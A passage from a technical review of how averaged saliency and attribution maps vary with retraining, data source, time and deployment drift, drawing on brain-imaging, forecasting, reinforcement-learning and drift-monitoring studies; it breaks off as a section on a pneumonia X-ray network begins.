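An averaged map often stays only roughly the same when the model is retrained or the data source changes. When researchers retrain a brain-imaging network, its averaged map usually highlights some of the same large regions as before, but the details change and the ranking of regions can too, even if accuracy stays about the same. Averaging over more inputs can't remove these differences, because they come from the networks. Averaging the maps of several trained networks reduces them, but the result no longer describes any one network.

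### Why more inputs don't help

Suppose the left and right hippocampus, brain structures that Alzheimer's disease damages, shrink by exactly the same amount in every patient. A network that uses only the left one and a network that uses only the right one then make identical predictions. If a region scores 1 when the network uses it and 0 otherwise, the averaged maps, with the left score first, are (1, 0) and (0, 1), however many patients they cover. Each average is correct for its own network. Neither accuracy nor error bars computed from one network's maps can show that the two networks use different sides.

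In general, we can split the map that training run $k$ gives for input $i$ into four parts:

$$A(f_k, x_i) = M + T_k + I_i + E_{ki}$$

$M$ is the mean map over all possible training runs and inputs. $T_k$ is what run $k$ adds to every input's map, $I_i$ is what input $i$ adds in every run, and $E_{ki}$ is the remainder. Write $t$, $v$ and $e$ for the expected squared norms of the last three parts. If we draw $K$ runs and $n$ inputs independently and average all $Kn$ maps, the expected squared distance from $M$ is

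$$\frac{t}{K} + \frac{v}{n} + \frac{e}{Kn}.$$

If $t = 1$, $v = 2$ and $e = 6$, the expected squared distance from $M$ is 1.08 with one network and 100 inputs. With 10,000 inputs it is still 1.0008, because the first term doesn't depend on $n$. With ten networks and 100 inputs, it falls to 0.126. A bootstrap over one network's inputs estimates only the sampling error, which is 0.08 with 100 inputs and 0.0008 with 10,000, so adding inputs makes the average look more certain while its distance from $M$ hardly changes.

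Whether $T_k$ counts as an error depends on the purpose of the map. For a hospital that wants to know what its own network does, $T_k$ is part of what the map should show. It is an error if the map is meant to describe the disease, or networks of this kind in general.

### Changing the seed, the data or both

To measure retraining variation alone, researchers can keep the data split fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. It is harder to change only the training data, because new data also changes the sequence of training steps, even with the same seed. A practical solution is to train several networks on each dataset. If sampling error is negligible and retraining variation is equally large for both datasets, two averages from the same dataset have an expected squared distance of $2t$, and two averages from different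 datasets have one of

$$2t + \lVert M_1 - M_2 \rVert^2,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the mean maps for the two datasets. If the first figure is 2.0 and the second is 2.6, the change of dataset accounts for 0.6.

Cross-validation usually changes the seed and the training data together, as it did in the multiple sclerosis study, but it changes the data only a little. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples.

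### Ten retrainings on the same scans

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained the same convolutional network ten times on the same data, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time. The full dataset had 969 MRI scans of 344 people from the public ADNI collection, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy, and 30 people from each group were held out for testing. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the two groups, ranged from 83% to 90%.

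For each network, they averaged the heatmaps of the test patients it classified correctly. One of their four methods was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive gradients. Its ten averages clearly differed. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, some gave a lot of weight to the cerebellum, and almost all highlighted the edges of the brain. Sampling error explains little of this because the networks were all tested on the same patients, although each may have classified a slightly different set of them correctly.

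Eitel and Ritter also divided the brain into regions, listed the ten highest-scoring regions in each run, and measured how much the lists overlapped. They ranked the regions separately by total attribution, by attribution per unit of volume, and by the ratio of patients' attribution to healthy people's.

| Method | Total | Per volume | Patients relative to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 97% | 88% | 78% |
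| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient × input | 73% | 69% | 46% |

The first column is the least informative because a large region gets a high total even if the scores are spread evenly over the brain. The cerebral white matter and the cerebellum therefore tend to be listed whatever the network uses. The second column corrects for size, and LRP runs still have almost nine out of ten regions in common. The ratios in the third column are less stable. Eitel and Ritter think this may be because healthy people's maps contain little attribution to divide by.

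They also scaled each average by its largest value and measured the distance between averages as the square root of the summed squared differences. For patients, the distance was 2,241 with LRP and 25,553 with occlusion. This measure depends on how much of the map has high scores, and occlusion gives coarse maps with large bright areas, so the larger distance doesn't show that occlusion is less stable. If one map has 100 times as many bright voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) as another, the same relative disagreement produces a distance ten times as large.

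Eitel and Ritter conclude that researchers should prefer methods that give similar maps in every run. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a survey, objects that this assumes the ten networks relied on the same regions. If they relied on different ones, a faithful method should give different maps. The survey adds that guided backpropagation may be consistent because its maps depend little on what the network learned. In an earlier test on photographs, they stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. This can't fully explain the consistency, since the method's ten averaged maps in Eitel and Ritter's experiment still differed visibly, but it shows why stability alone is a poor way to choose a method.

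### Masks made for a whole group

Researchers can test the method on a fixed network first to find out whether the method or the network is unstable. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) did this with a mask-based method in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*. Their networks detected Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter, the tissue that shrinks in patients. A mask fills in grey matter at chosen places so that a patient's brain looks healthy there. For each trained network, an optimiser searched for a small, smooth mask that would make the network classify the patients it had correctly identified as healthy instead.

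A group mask comes from one optimisation over all the patients, so it is not an average of separate maps. If filling in either hippocampus were enough to change the network's output for every patient, the optimiser would tend to cover only one, because it penalises large masks. Separate masks might cover the left hippocampus in half the patients and the right in the other half, and their average would show both at half strength. Group masks could therefore exaggerate the differences between networks.

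The test on fixed networks suggests that arbitrary choices by the optimiser between equally good masks were not a serious problem. For each of five trained networks, the researchers made one mask from ADNI patients and another from patients in AIBL, an Australian study. They calculated how strongly each mask covered 120 brain regions and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the masks share no region. The five pairs scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Arbitrary choices would probably have produced lower scores.

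Retraining had a much larger effect. Masks from five networks trained on the same split with different starting weights had a mean similarity of 0.69. Masks from the five networks in a cross-validation, which all had test accuracies between 86% and 90%, had a mean similarity of 0.65. Masks made for different individual patients with a trained network had a mean similarity of 0.80, so retraining changed the masks more than switching to another patient did. The comparison isn't exact, because the individual masks had a much stronger penalty on size and roughness.

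The researchers also applied the mask made for one network to patients' scans and gave the masked scans to another network. In their tests of the method's settings, masks reduced the probability of Alzheimer's disease to less than one in a million in the network they were made for. Other networks still gave a mean probability of about 0.8, both for reruns on the same split and for different folds. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it shows that the networks themselves behave differently, with one often not needing what another needed to recognise the disease.

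The masks still had some anatomy in common. Among the five regions that each fold's mask covered most strongly, a hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus appeared in all five folds, the fusiform gyrus in four and the amygdala in three. Other regions, such as the putamen and the thalamus, appeared in only one. A claim that these networks use the area around the hippocampus would therefore still hold after retraining, unlike a claim about the thalamus.

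### Folds and larger training sets

The networks in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* predicted a person's sex from brain activity. Differences between the paper's lists of the top 20 regions reflect both retraining and sampling error. The table shows the share of top regions that matched the whole group's list, for the paper's saliency method and for class activation mapping.

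| Maps averaged | Class | Paper's method | Class activation mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fold (about 95 people) | Female | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| One fold (about 95 people) | Male | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Five folds (about 470 people) | Female | 92.5% | 70.0% |
| Five folds (about 470 people) | Male | 87.5% | 92.5% |

Under the paper's method, about 13 of the 20 regions matched with one fold and 17 to 19 with five. The increase has at least three causes that the design can't separate: the five-fold average covers more people, covers five trained networks instead of one, and makes up half of the whole-group average. The paper concludes that its method is more robust than class activation mapping, but the older method did better in the last row.

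Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, used far more data, drawing 10,000 people at random from 12,314 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a network to sort these people into ten groups by age and sex, and calculated each brain region's share of the relevance. They repeated this 20 times with new random training, validation and test sets. For most regions, the share stayed within a narrow range, apart from a few outlying runs. They give no score for the agreement between runs. The correlation of 0.92 they report is between two saliency methods, each averaged over all 20 runs.

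A larger training set may well make averaged maps more stable. Eitel and Ritter trained on scans of only 248 people, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspect that too little data made their networks unstable. But Abrol and colleagues also used a different task and reported scores for whole regions, which hide changes within a region. Two of their random training sets would share about 81% of their members, so the 20 runs did not test the effect of a new population.

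### A new source of data

A new data source can change an averaged map by changing the inputs being averaged or the data used to train the network. In the comparison of ADNI and AIBL masks, each network stayed fixed, so only the inputs differed, and the masks changed little. Hassid and colleagues likewise found that attention averages from one collection of English texts worked almost as well on tasks that used other texts.

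Munroe and colleagues describe a study that trained one network on ADNI scans and another on a similar private collection. The two networks' attention maps had a correlation of 0.59, which was statistically significant but means that a linear fit to one map would explain only about 35% of the variance in the other. Retraining alone could be responsible for much of the remaining disagreement, because Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' networks had a cosine similarity of only 0.69 even when they were trained on exactly the same scans. But correlation and cosine similarity are different scales, so comparing the two figures can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the data source. Finding out would require training several networks on each collection.

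Few researchers test this. Of the 75 brain-imaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 62 did not evaluate robustness. The reviewers report that three studies compared networks trained on different data sources and that all three found stable maps. But one of the three, the ADNI and AIBL comparison, used the same networks for both datasets.

Differences in how scans were prepared can also look like differences between populations. According to the review, removing the skull from the images often changes the maps, and in one study of autism the important features changed with the number of regions in the brain atlas. Averages from two hospitals are therefore comparable only if both sets of scans went through the same preparation steps.

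### Averaging over trained models

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured retraining variation on ordinary photographs. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, to recognise ten kinds of object. All 30 had an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the norm of the first by the norm of the second:

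$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

If we calculate the retained share over networks instead of inputs, it equals $\text{SNR}^2/(1 + \text{SNR}^2)$, where SNR is this signal-to-noise ratio. The last column below applies this formula to the published mean ratios, so its figures are approximate.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Retained share over networks |
|---|---|---|
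| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 85% |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 58% |
| LIME | 1.00 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 33% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 30% |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 26% |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 13% |

With most of these methods, much of a single network's map for a photograph is specific to that network. Grad-CAM's last-layer maps are the exception, probably partly because they are too coarse to show small shifts. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that responds closely to the features a particular model uses may also show the effect of that model's starting weights more clearly, so SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad method.

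Starting every network from the same weights helped only a little. In a separate comparison, it raised the ratio for gradient maps from 0.69 to 0.83, which by the same formula reduces the part that varies between networks from about 67% to 59%. The remaining variation comes from other randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. In tests with small networks, extra layers and non-linear steps lowered the ratio, while wider layers raised it.

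These figures describe maps of one photograph at a time, so the variation combines $T_k$ and $E_{ki}$. Averaging over many photographs removes $E_{ki}$ but keeps $T_k$, so an averaged map from one network should be more stable than the table suggests. The experiment doesn't show by how much.

Averaging over networks reduces both parts. The signal-to-noise ratio of the mean grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5 times, from 0.39 to 2.1 for SHAP and from 0.59 to 3.2 for gradients. This takes a lot of computation, because each network has to be trained separately. It also does not remove any effect of the architecture, training settings or saliency method, because all the networks share them.

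Woerl and colleagues recommend this average for people who use a network to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond. It is less useful for auditing a particular network. In the earlier example, the average over the two networks is (0.5, 0.5), which correctly shows that both sides of the brain are informative. But each network uses only one side, and a hospital that has installed the first one needs to know that it doesn't use the right side.

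Later work found more stable maps for some models. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained each of its architectures with ten seeds to predict people's judgements of whether images are authentic. Within an architecture, Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent across seeds, and LIME maps had a mean correlation of about 0.85. The highest-scoring areas overlapped less for LIME than for Grad-CAM. These comparisons also use single-input maps, and they show that how much maps vary with retraining depends heavily on the task and the network.

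A conclusion drawn from the maps can also be more stable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) acknowledges that attributions change with the seed, but looks for shortcuts by correlating different models' attributions over image regions. Its main correlations were highly stable across seeds in two image networks. *CASE* (2025) ranks saliency methods by how much their maps change with the class being explained. The ranking stayed consistent when an image network was retrained with five seeds, although this test did not directly compare the maps from different seeds.

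Some explanation methods need their own training, which adds variation even when the explained model stays fixed. *AtomEx* (2026) trains a second model to imitate an image transformer and to explain its decisions with groups of image areas. With three different seeds, the second model matched the transformer's decisions at least 97% of the time. Between any two seeds, at most two of the groups that counted towards the class lacked a counterpart. Matched groups had a Jaccard index between 0.33 and 0.85, compared with about 0.05 for unrelated images. For pictures of beagles, one seed had a separate group for the muzzle that another lacked, and a third seed's explanation included specks of grass. Retraining the explainer as well as the model would therefore help test whether an average of such explanations is stable.

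### Repeatable maps can still be wrong

A map that recurs in every run may still be misleading about the disease. If scanner brightness differs between patients and healthy people, as Lopatina and colleagues feared in their multiple sclerosis data, every retrained network can learn that shortcut. An average over 50 networks would then show more clearly what the networks use, even though it isn't a sign of the disease. Conversely, the two networks that each use a different hippocampus have maps that disagree completely, although each map correctly shows the region its network uses.

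Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, compared averaged maps with outside evidence. They trained 32 network designs on ADNI scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people and kept the most accurate, which was 87% accurate in five-fold cross-validation. They averaged the heatmaps of all 502 people, each produced by the network that had not trained on that person's scan. Because five networks contributed, this average already evens out some retraining variation.

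Wang and colleagues compared the maps with outside evidence, a meta-analysis of 77 studies (3,817 participants) that shows where Alzheimer's disease changes brain tissue. They measured agreement by the Dice overlap, which is twice the volume two regions share divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no volume. The best overlaps were 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.54 for guided Grad-CAM (which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation), and 0.50 for LRP. The weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.48.

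These figures are optimistic because, for each method, the researchers tried 17 levels of smoothing and 50 cutoffs and reported the best of the 850 results. Some smoothing is reasonable, since the meta-analysis also blurs the locations it combines, but choosing the settings that best match the meta-analysis raises every method's score. The linear classifier gained the most from smoothing, more than 0.3, so the small gap between it and the networks depends on how the smoothing was chosen.

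The overlap also measures agreement with the disease, not faithfulness to the network. If a network diagnosed patients from the hippocampus alone, a faithful map would miss most of the other affected regions and have a low overlap. Conversely, Guided Grad-CAM came close to the best score here, but *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* reports that its maps, like those of guided backpropagation, did not change when researchers randomised a network's weights. A map can resemble the known anatomy partly because it follows visible structures in the scan.

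Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew where the useful information was. They took scans of 250 healthy people, made 40 noisy copies of each, and brightened the hippocampus in half of the images. Networks learned to detect the change with about 90% accuracy, and the best overlaps with the hippocampus were 0.80 for integrated gradients, 0.77 for LRP and 0.76 for guided Grad-CAM. This is better evidence that the maps can highlight the right region, since the brightened area was the only difference between the two classes. A faithful map could still score below 1, because a network can detect the change from only part of the hippocampus.

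## How do averaged maps change over time?

An averaged map can change because the model changed or because its inputs did, and the map alone can't show which. Studies can separate the two causes by holding one fixed. The choice depends on whether "time" means steps within a sequence, stages of training, or batches of data that arrive after deployment.

| Kind of time | What changes | What stays fixed |
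|---|---|---|
| Steps within a sequence, video or game | The stretch of input that the model reads | The trained model |
| Checkpoints during training | The model's weights | The inputs used to compute the maps |
| Batches of data after deployment | The population of inputs | The trained model |

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Unlike independently trained models, each one develops from the one before.

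The scoring method, including any background sample for SHAP, has to stay fixed in every case.

### Steps within a sequence

Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, built a forecasting network with attention maps that are easy to average. At each forecast time $t$, the network reads a fixed stretch of past values and gives each position in it a weight. Positions count from the moment of the forecast, so "24 hours earlier" means the same thing in every map. For forecasts $\tau$ steps ahead, the average weight at position $n$ over $T$ forecast times is

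$$\bar{\alpha}(n, \tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha(t, n, \tau).$$

The network also avoids a problem with averaging attention maps over heads. In an ordinary transformer, each head applies its map to its own value vectors, so the network does not use the mean of the maps. In this network, the heads share one set of value vectors, and the layer multiplies them by the mean of the heads' maps.

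Lim and colleagues averaged the maps over the test data of four real datasets. Attention peaked at daily intervals for the hourly electricity use of 370 customers and the hourly traffic on 440 freeways around San Francisco. For daily grocery sales, it had a weaker weekly rhythm and fell mostly on the last few days. For the volatility of 31 stock indices (how much their prices fluctuate), average attention was roughly flat over the past year of trading.

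An averaged map can be flat even when each single map has a sharp peak, because the peaks fall at different positions. This can happen even when the network always attends to the same date, if positions are counted back from the forecast. Suppose the network attends only to the day of a market crash. That day is one step back in the next day's map, two steps back in the map after that, and so on. Over 100 days, the average has a weight of 0.01 at each of 100 positions.

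To find unusual periods, Lim and colleagues measured how far each map departs from the average. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ that each sum to one, the distance is

$$\kappa(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the average over two positions is (0.5, 0.5) and the map at one moment is (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the two weights at each position and adding the square roots of the products gives $\sqrt{0.45} + \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.8944$, so the distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8944} \approx 0.32$. A map of (0.1, 0.9) is equally far from the average, so you can't tell from the distance where attention moved, only that it did. The researchers averaged this distance over all forecast horizons to get one number for each moment.

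They applied the measure to the S&P 500 stock index from 2001 to 2015 and marked every moment when the distance exceeded 0.3. The peaks fell in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The network weighted past days about equally in calm periods and gave more weight to sharp changes in trend in turbulent ones. This is a good example of a shift that a flat average can hide, but it covers only one index, over years that the network had trained on.

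The threshold of 0.3 also wouldn't suit every model. In the earlier example of four maps with all their weight in different quadrants, each map is 0.71 from the average, so every moment would count as unusual even if nothing unusual had happened. A threshold has to allow for how far maps normally are from their average.

The changes in attention seem to matter for the forecasts. Lim and colleagues tested a version with one learned attention matrix for all inputs, and another without the layers that process neighbouring time steps. These two changes to the architecture were the most damaging, raising one measure of forecast error by more than 6% on average.

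Summaries that add up scores over time before averaging over inputs, as in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, can't show how the scores change over time.

### Checkpoints during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracks averaged saliency as agents learn to play games by trial and error. The paper uses "attention" to mean saliency, since the agents' networks were convolutional and had no attention maps.

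A pixel-by-pixel average would be of little use here because the ball is in a different place in every frame. Beylier and colleagues instead added up the saliency on each meaningful object, such as the ball, the paddle or the displayed score, and averaged these totals over 50 inputs. Their main method was LRP, in two passes. The first pass gives each unit $k$ in the last hidden layer a relevance $R_k(x)$ for the output on input $x$, and the researchers kept the units that together account for 90% of the total. The second pass traces each of those units back to the pixels. If $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance that unit $k$ passes to all the pixels of object $o$, the object's place in the profile is

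$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $S$ the set of units kept.

The researchers used the same 50 inputs at every checkpoint, so any change in the profile could only come from the network's weights. But a fixed set may not resemble what a particular agent sees when it plays, so they repeated the Breakout analysis with new frames at each checkpoint. The overall trends and final profiles were similar, but for two of the four learning algorithms, the heights of the ball and brick curves differed between the two analyses partway through training.

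Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on four Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Early in training, saliency moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle with all four algorithms, before the agents' results noticeably improved. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Despite this difference, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of about 400.

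The researchers then tested whether the difference affected behaviour. When they changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is much stronger evidence than the profiles alone, because it shows that the agents with high saliency on the bricks depended on how the bricks looked.

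A further experiment suggested that one cause is the replay buffer, which stores past experience for DQN and QR-DQN to learn from repeatedly. Enlarging the buffer raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably not the whole explanation.

To vary the reward instead of the algorithm, the researchers built three versions of Pong. When a second ball brought no reward, the agents' saliency was mostly on the first ball, with some on the second. When each hit of the second ball earned a point, it was mostly on the second ball. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. Agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, but those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes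 chose that ball.

The third set of tasks used a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more saliency than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Beylier and colleagues conclude that the agents trained with fixed buttons had come to rely too much on their sense of the arm's position. But the agents trained with moving buttons had hardly learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button group, so the two groups also differed greatly in skill.

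The team repeated the main analyses with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method that blurs small parts of the image. All the methods found that DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks, and all found the same preferences between the two balls in Pong. They disagreed on how much saliency each object received:

- LRP put most of its saliency on objects, whereas each of the other methods put more than 60% on the background in the Pong variants.
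- SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, possibly because blurred saliency from the ball or score display spread into them.
- The three alternatives gave the agent's displayed score more weight in Pong than LRP did. The researchers suspect that this saliency really belonged to the paddle when it was near the top of the screen.
- With gradient maps, the buttons again had more saliency in agents trained with moving buttons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

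Changes over training and differences between groups of agents are therefore more reliable than an object's share of the saliency at any one checkpoint. Size also inflates an object's share, as it did for large brain regions. Doubling the size of the ball increased its saliency before the agent had learned anything.

### Batches of data after deployment

Once a model is in use, labels showing whether it was right may arrive late or not at all. Attributions need no labels, so companies use them to watch for trouble. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial service that ranks features by their attributions in the training data and again in live data. Let $a(f)$ be feature $f$'s score in the training data, $f_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the training ranking, and $f'_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking. The service calculates

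$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

and raises an alert if the result falls below 0.9. The measure is 1 if the order hasn't changed, however much the live scores have. It can also miss a change at the top. If three features have training scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first two swap places, the result is 0.91 and there is no alert. A complete reversal gives 0.81.

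A bigger difficulty is that the average can change when only the mix of inputs does. Suppose a hospital model produces a map of (0.8, 0.2) for patients with breathing problems and (0.2, 0.8) for patients with injuries, where the first score is for breathing rate and the second for the reported complaint. If 25% of patients have breathing problems and the rest have injuries, the average is (0.35, 0.65). If an epidemic raises the share with breathing problems to 75%, the average becomes (0.65, 0.35). The ranking of the two scores reverses, although the model and its map for each kind of patient are unchanged.

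An averaged map can also stay the same when the single-input maps change, because different sets of maps can have the same average. If half the patients in one month have one kind of problem and half have the other, the average is (0.5, 0.5). If every patient in the next month has both problems and a map of (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, although every single-input map differs from those of the month before.

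We can separate the two effects if we can sort inputs into groups. Let $q_g$ be group $g$'s share of the inputs and $m_g$ its average map, with primes for the later period. The change in the overall average is

$$\sum_g (q'_g - q_g)\, m_g + \sum_g q'_g\, (m'_g - m_g).$$

The first sum is the effect of changes in the mix of groups, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. In the epidemic example, the second sum is zero. When the model is fixed, a non-zero second sum means that the inputs within a group have changed, so using finer groups might move that effect into the first sum.

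### A hospital during the pandemic

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department in Southampton, England, from before the COVID-19 pandemic, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. To track changes over time, they then kept the model fixed and averaged its SHAP values for each week.

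The researchers first had to account for a rise in the admission rate. SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline, so their average size grew as more patients were likely to need a bed. To compare weeks fairly, the team took the absolute values and divided them by their total for each patient. Each score became a share of that total, so it can change when only other features' scores change. If two features' scores go from (2, 2) to (2, 1), the first feature's share rises from 50% to 67% even though its score stays the same.

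When the pandemic began, the average importance scores for breathing rate, triage category and mode of arrival all rose. The score for mode of arrival rose because fewer people walked in and those who came by ambulance were more likely to need admission. Vital signs were also recorded for a larger share of patients, which may explain some of the rise for breathing rate.

The model's accuracy changed less than the patients did. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Accuracy showed no clear drop in the first weeks of the pandemic, although behaviour at the hospital was already changing. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that attributions could prompt retraining before performance suffers. But average attributions may also shift because the model is responding correctly to new patients, so a shift is a reason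 to investigate but does not prove a fault.

### Stable averages and failing models

Average attributions can stay stable while a model's performance gets worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, perturbed the age and race data in COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants, and gave the altered records to a fixed model that predicts reoffending. Under strong perturbation, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Zafar and colleagues report that rankings by mean absolute SHAP value remained largely stable. Age was not among the top five features before or after the perturbation, so a top-five list could not show whether its importance had changed.

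Dropping the signs probably made matters worse. If the average predicted risk rises, the sum of the signed averages must also rise, but the sum of the absolute averages need not. The average risk very likely did rise, since many more people were wrongly flagged in both groups.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), a fixed fraud detector processed four successive batches of 59,054 card transactions. Feature rankings in neighbouring batches correlated at 0.81 to 0.83. Ozechi also replaced each transaction's five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. The change was 9.1% smaller in the last batch than in the first, which suggests that the explanations became slightly less faithful. This evidence is modest because the top five features held less than a fifth of the total importance. Comparing only neighbouring batches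 can also miss slow drift that adds up.

Attributions can't reveal when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes. They depend on the model and its inputs, so every map stays the same while the predictions become wrong. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Explanation Shift* that their method has this limit, even though it compares the full distributions of SHAP values instead of their averages. They train a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the features interact with the model as before.

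An example from that work shows what averages can miss. The target is the product of two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, but the distributions of SHAP values clearly change in samples of 50,000. For the exact product, each feature's SHAP value is half of $x_1 x_2$, so the signed average rises from 0 to 0.1, while the absolute average rises only from 0.318 to 0.325.

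Averaged attributions of the model's error can reveal other faults, but they require labeled data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the model's overall error did not visibly change, but the contribution of one room's feature to the error changed sharply.

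### Early warning in changing networks

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests whether attributions change before a model fails. The model classifies graphs (nodes joined by edges), and a separate explainer scores the edges. The model and explainer stayed fixed while the graphs changed.

The researchers first had to correct the average. An absent edge scores zero, so an edge that scores 0.8 whenever it is present averages 0.72 if it appears in 90% of graphs and 0.24 if it appears in 30%. Dividing by the fraction of graphs that contain the edge gives 0.8 in both cases. Node numbering caused a second problem. The researchers measured what fraction of the score on the originally important edges had disappeared. Renumbering the nodes, which leaves the graph itself unchanged, shifted this measure by 0.69 in artificial graphs and 0.83 in real ones.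 This is an alignment failure, and the shift fell to zero when they grouped edges by the number of connections at each end node.

The model output sets of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. In three of the four kinds of gradual change, the corrected measure raised an alarm before this guarantee failed, by a median of 8 to 13 steps. In the fourth, where new nodes took over existing connections, the alarm came 14 steps after the guarantee failed. A second measure, which tracks how the scores are distributed among groups of edges, raised the alarm 8.5 steps before the failure in that case. The researchers added this measure after seeing the first one's late alarm, so it needs a new test.

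The warning came early because the model had two patterns it could use. As one pattern faded, the scores moved to the other while the predictions were still correct. Of 30 trained models, 18 could classify well from the second pattern alone. When nodes disappeared, those 18 gave a median warning of 29 steps. The other 12 typically gave no advance warning.

When the researchers added irrelevant edges throughout the graphs, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main measure never raised an alarm. Simply comparing how many connections the nodes had, without using the model, detected this change in nearly every run. This comparison also gave slightly earlier warnings overall, with a median of 8 steps against 3 for the main measure, when both used thresholds that avoided false alarms on harmless changes.

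On a real network of Bitcoin transactions, the main measure detected artificial changes a median of 27 steps before the model's accuracy fell, with no false alarms in 15 unchanged runs. But after a real event in the data, the sudden closure of an online black market, the model missed many illicit transactions, and none of the methods that work without labels gave any warning.

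## When do averaged and single-input maps lead to different conclusions?

An averaged map and a single-input map can differ even when both are accurate, because the averaged map describes a population of inputs and the single-input map describes one decision. In published studies, researchers often also scale the two kinds of map differently or choose the single examples by hand. Scoring both kinds on the same measure makes the comparison fairer. When researchers have scored single-input maps against a fixed map that ignores the input, many saliency methods have done no better than the fixed map.

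### A network that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others, so a network could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

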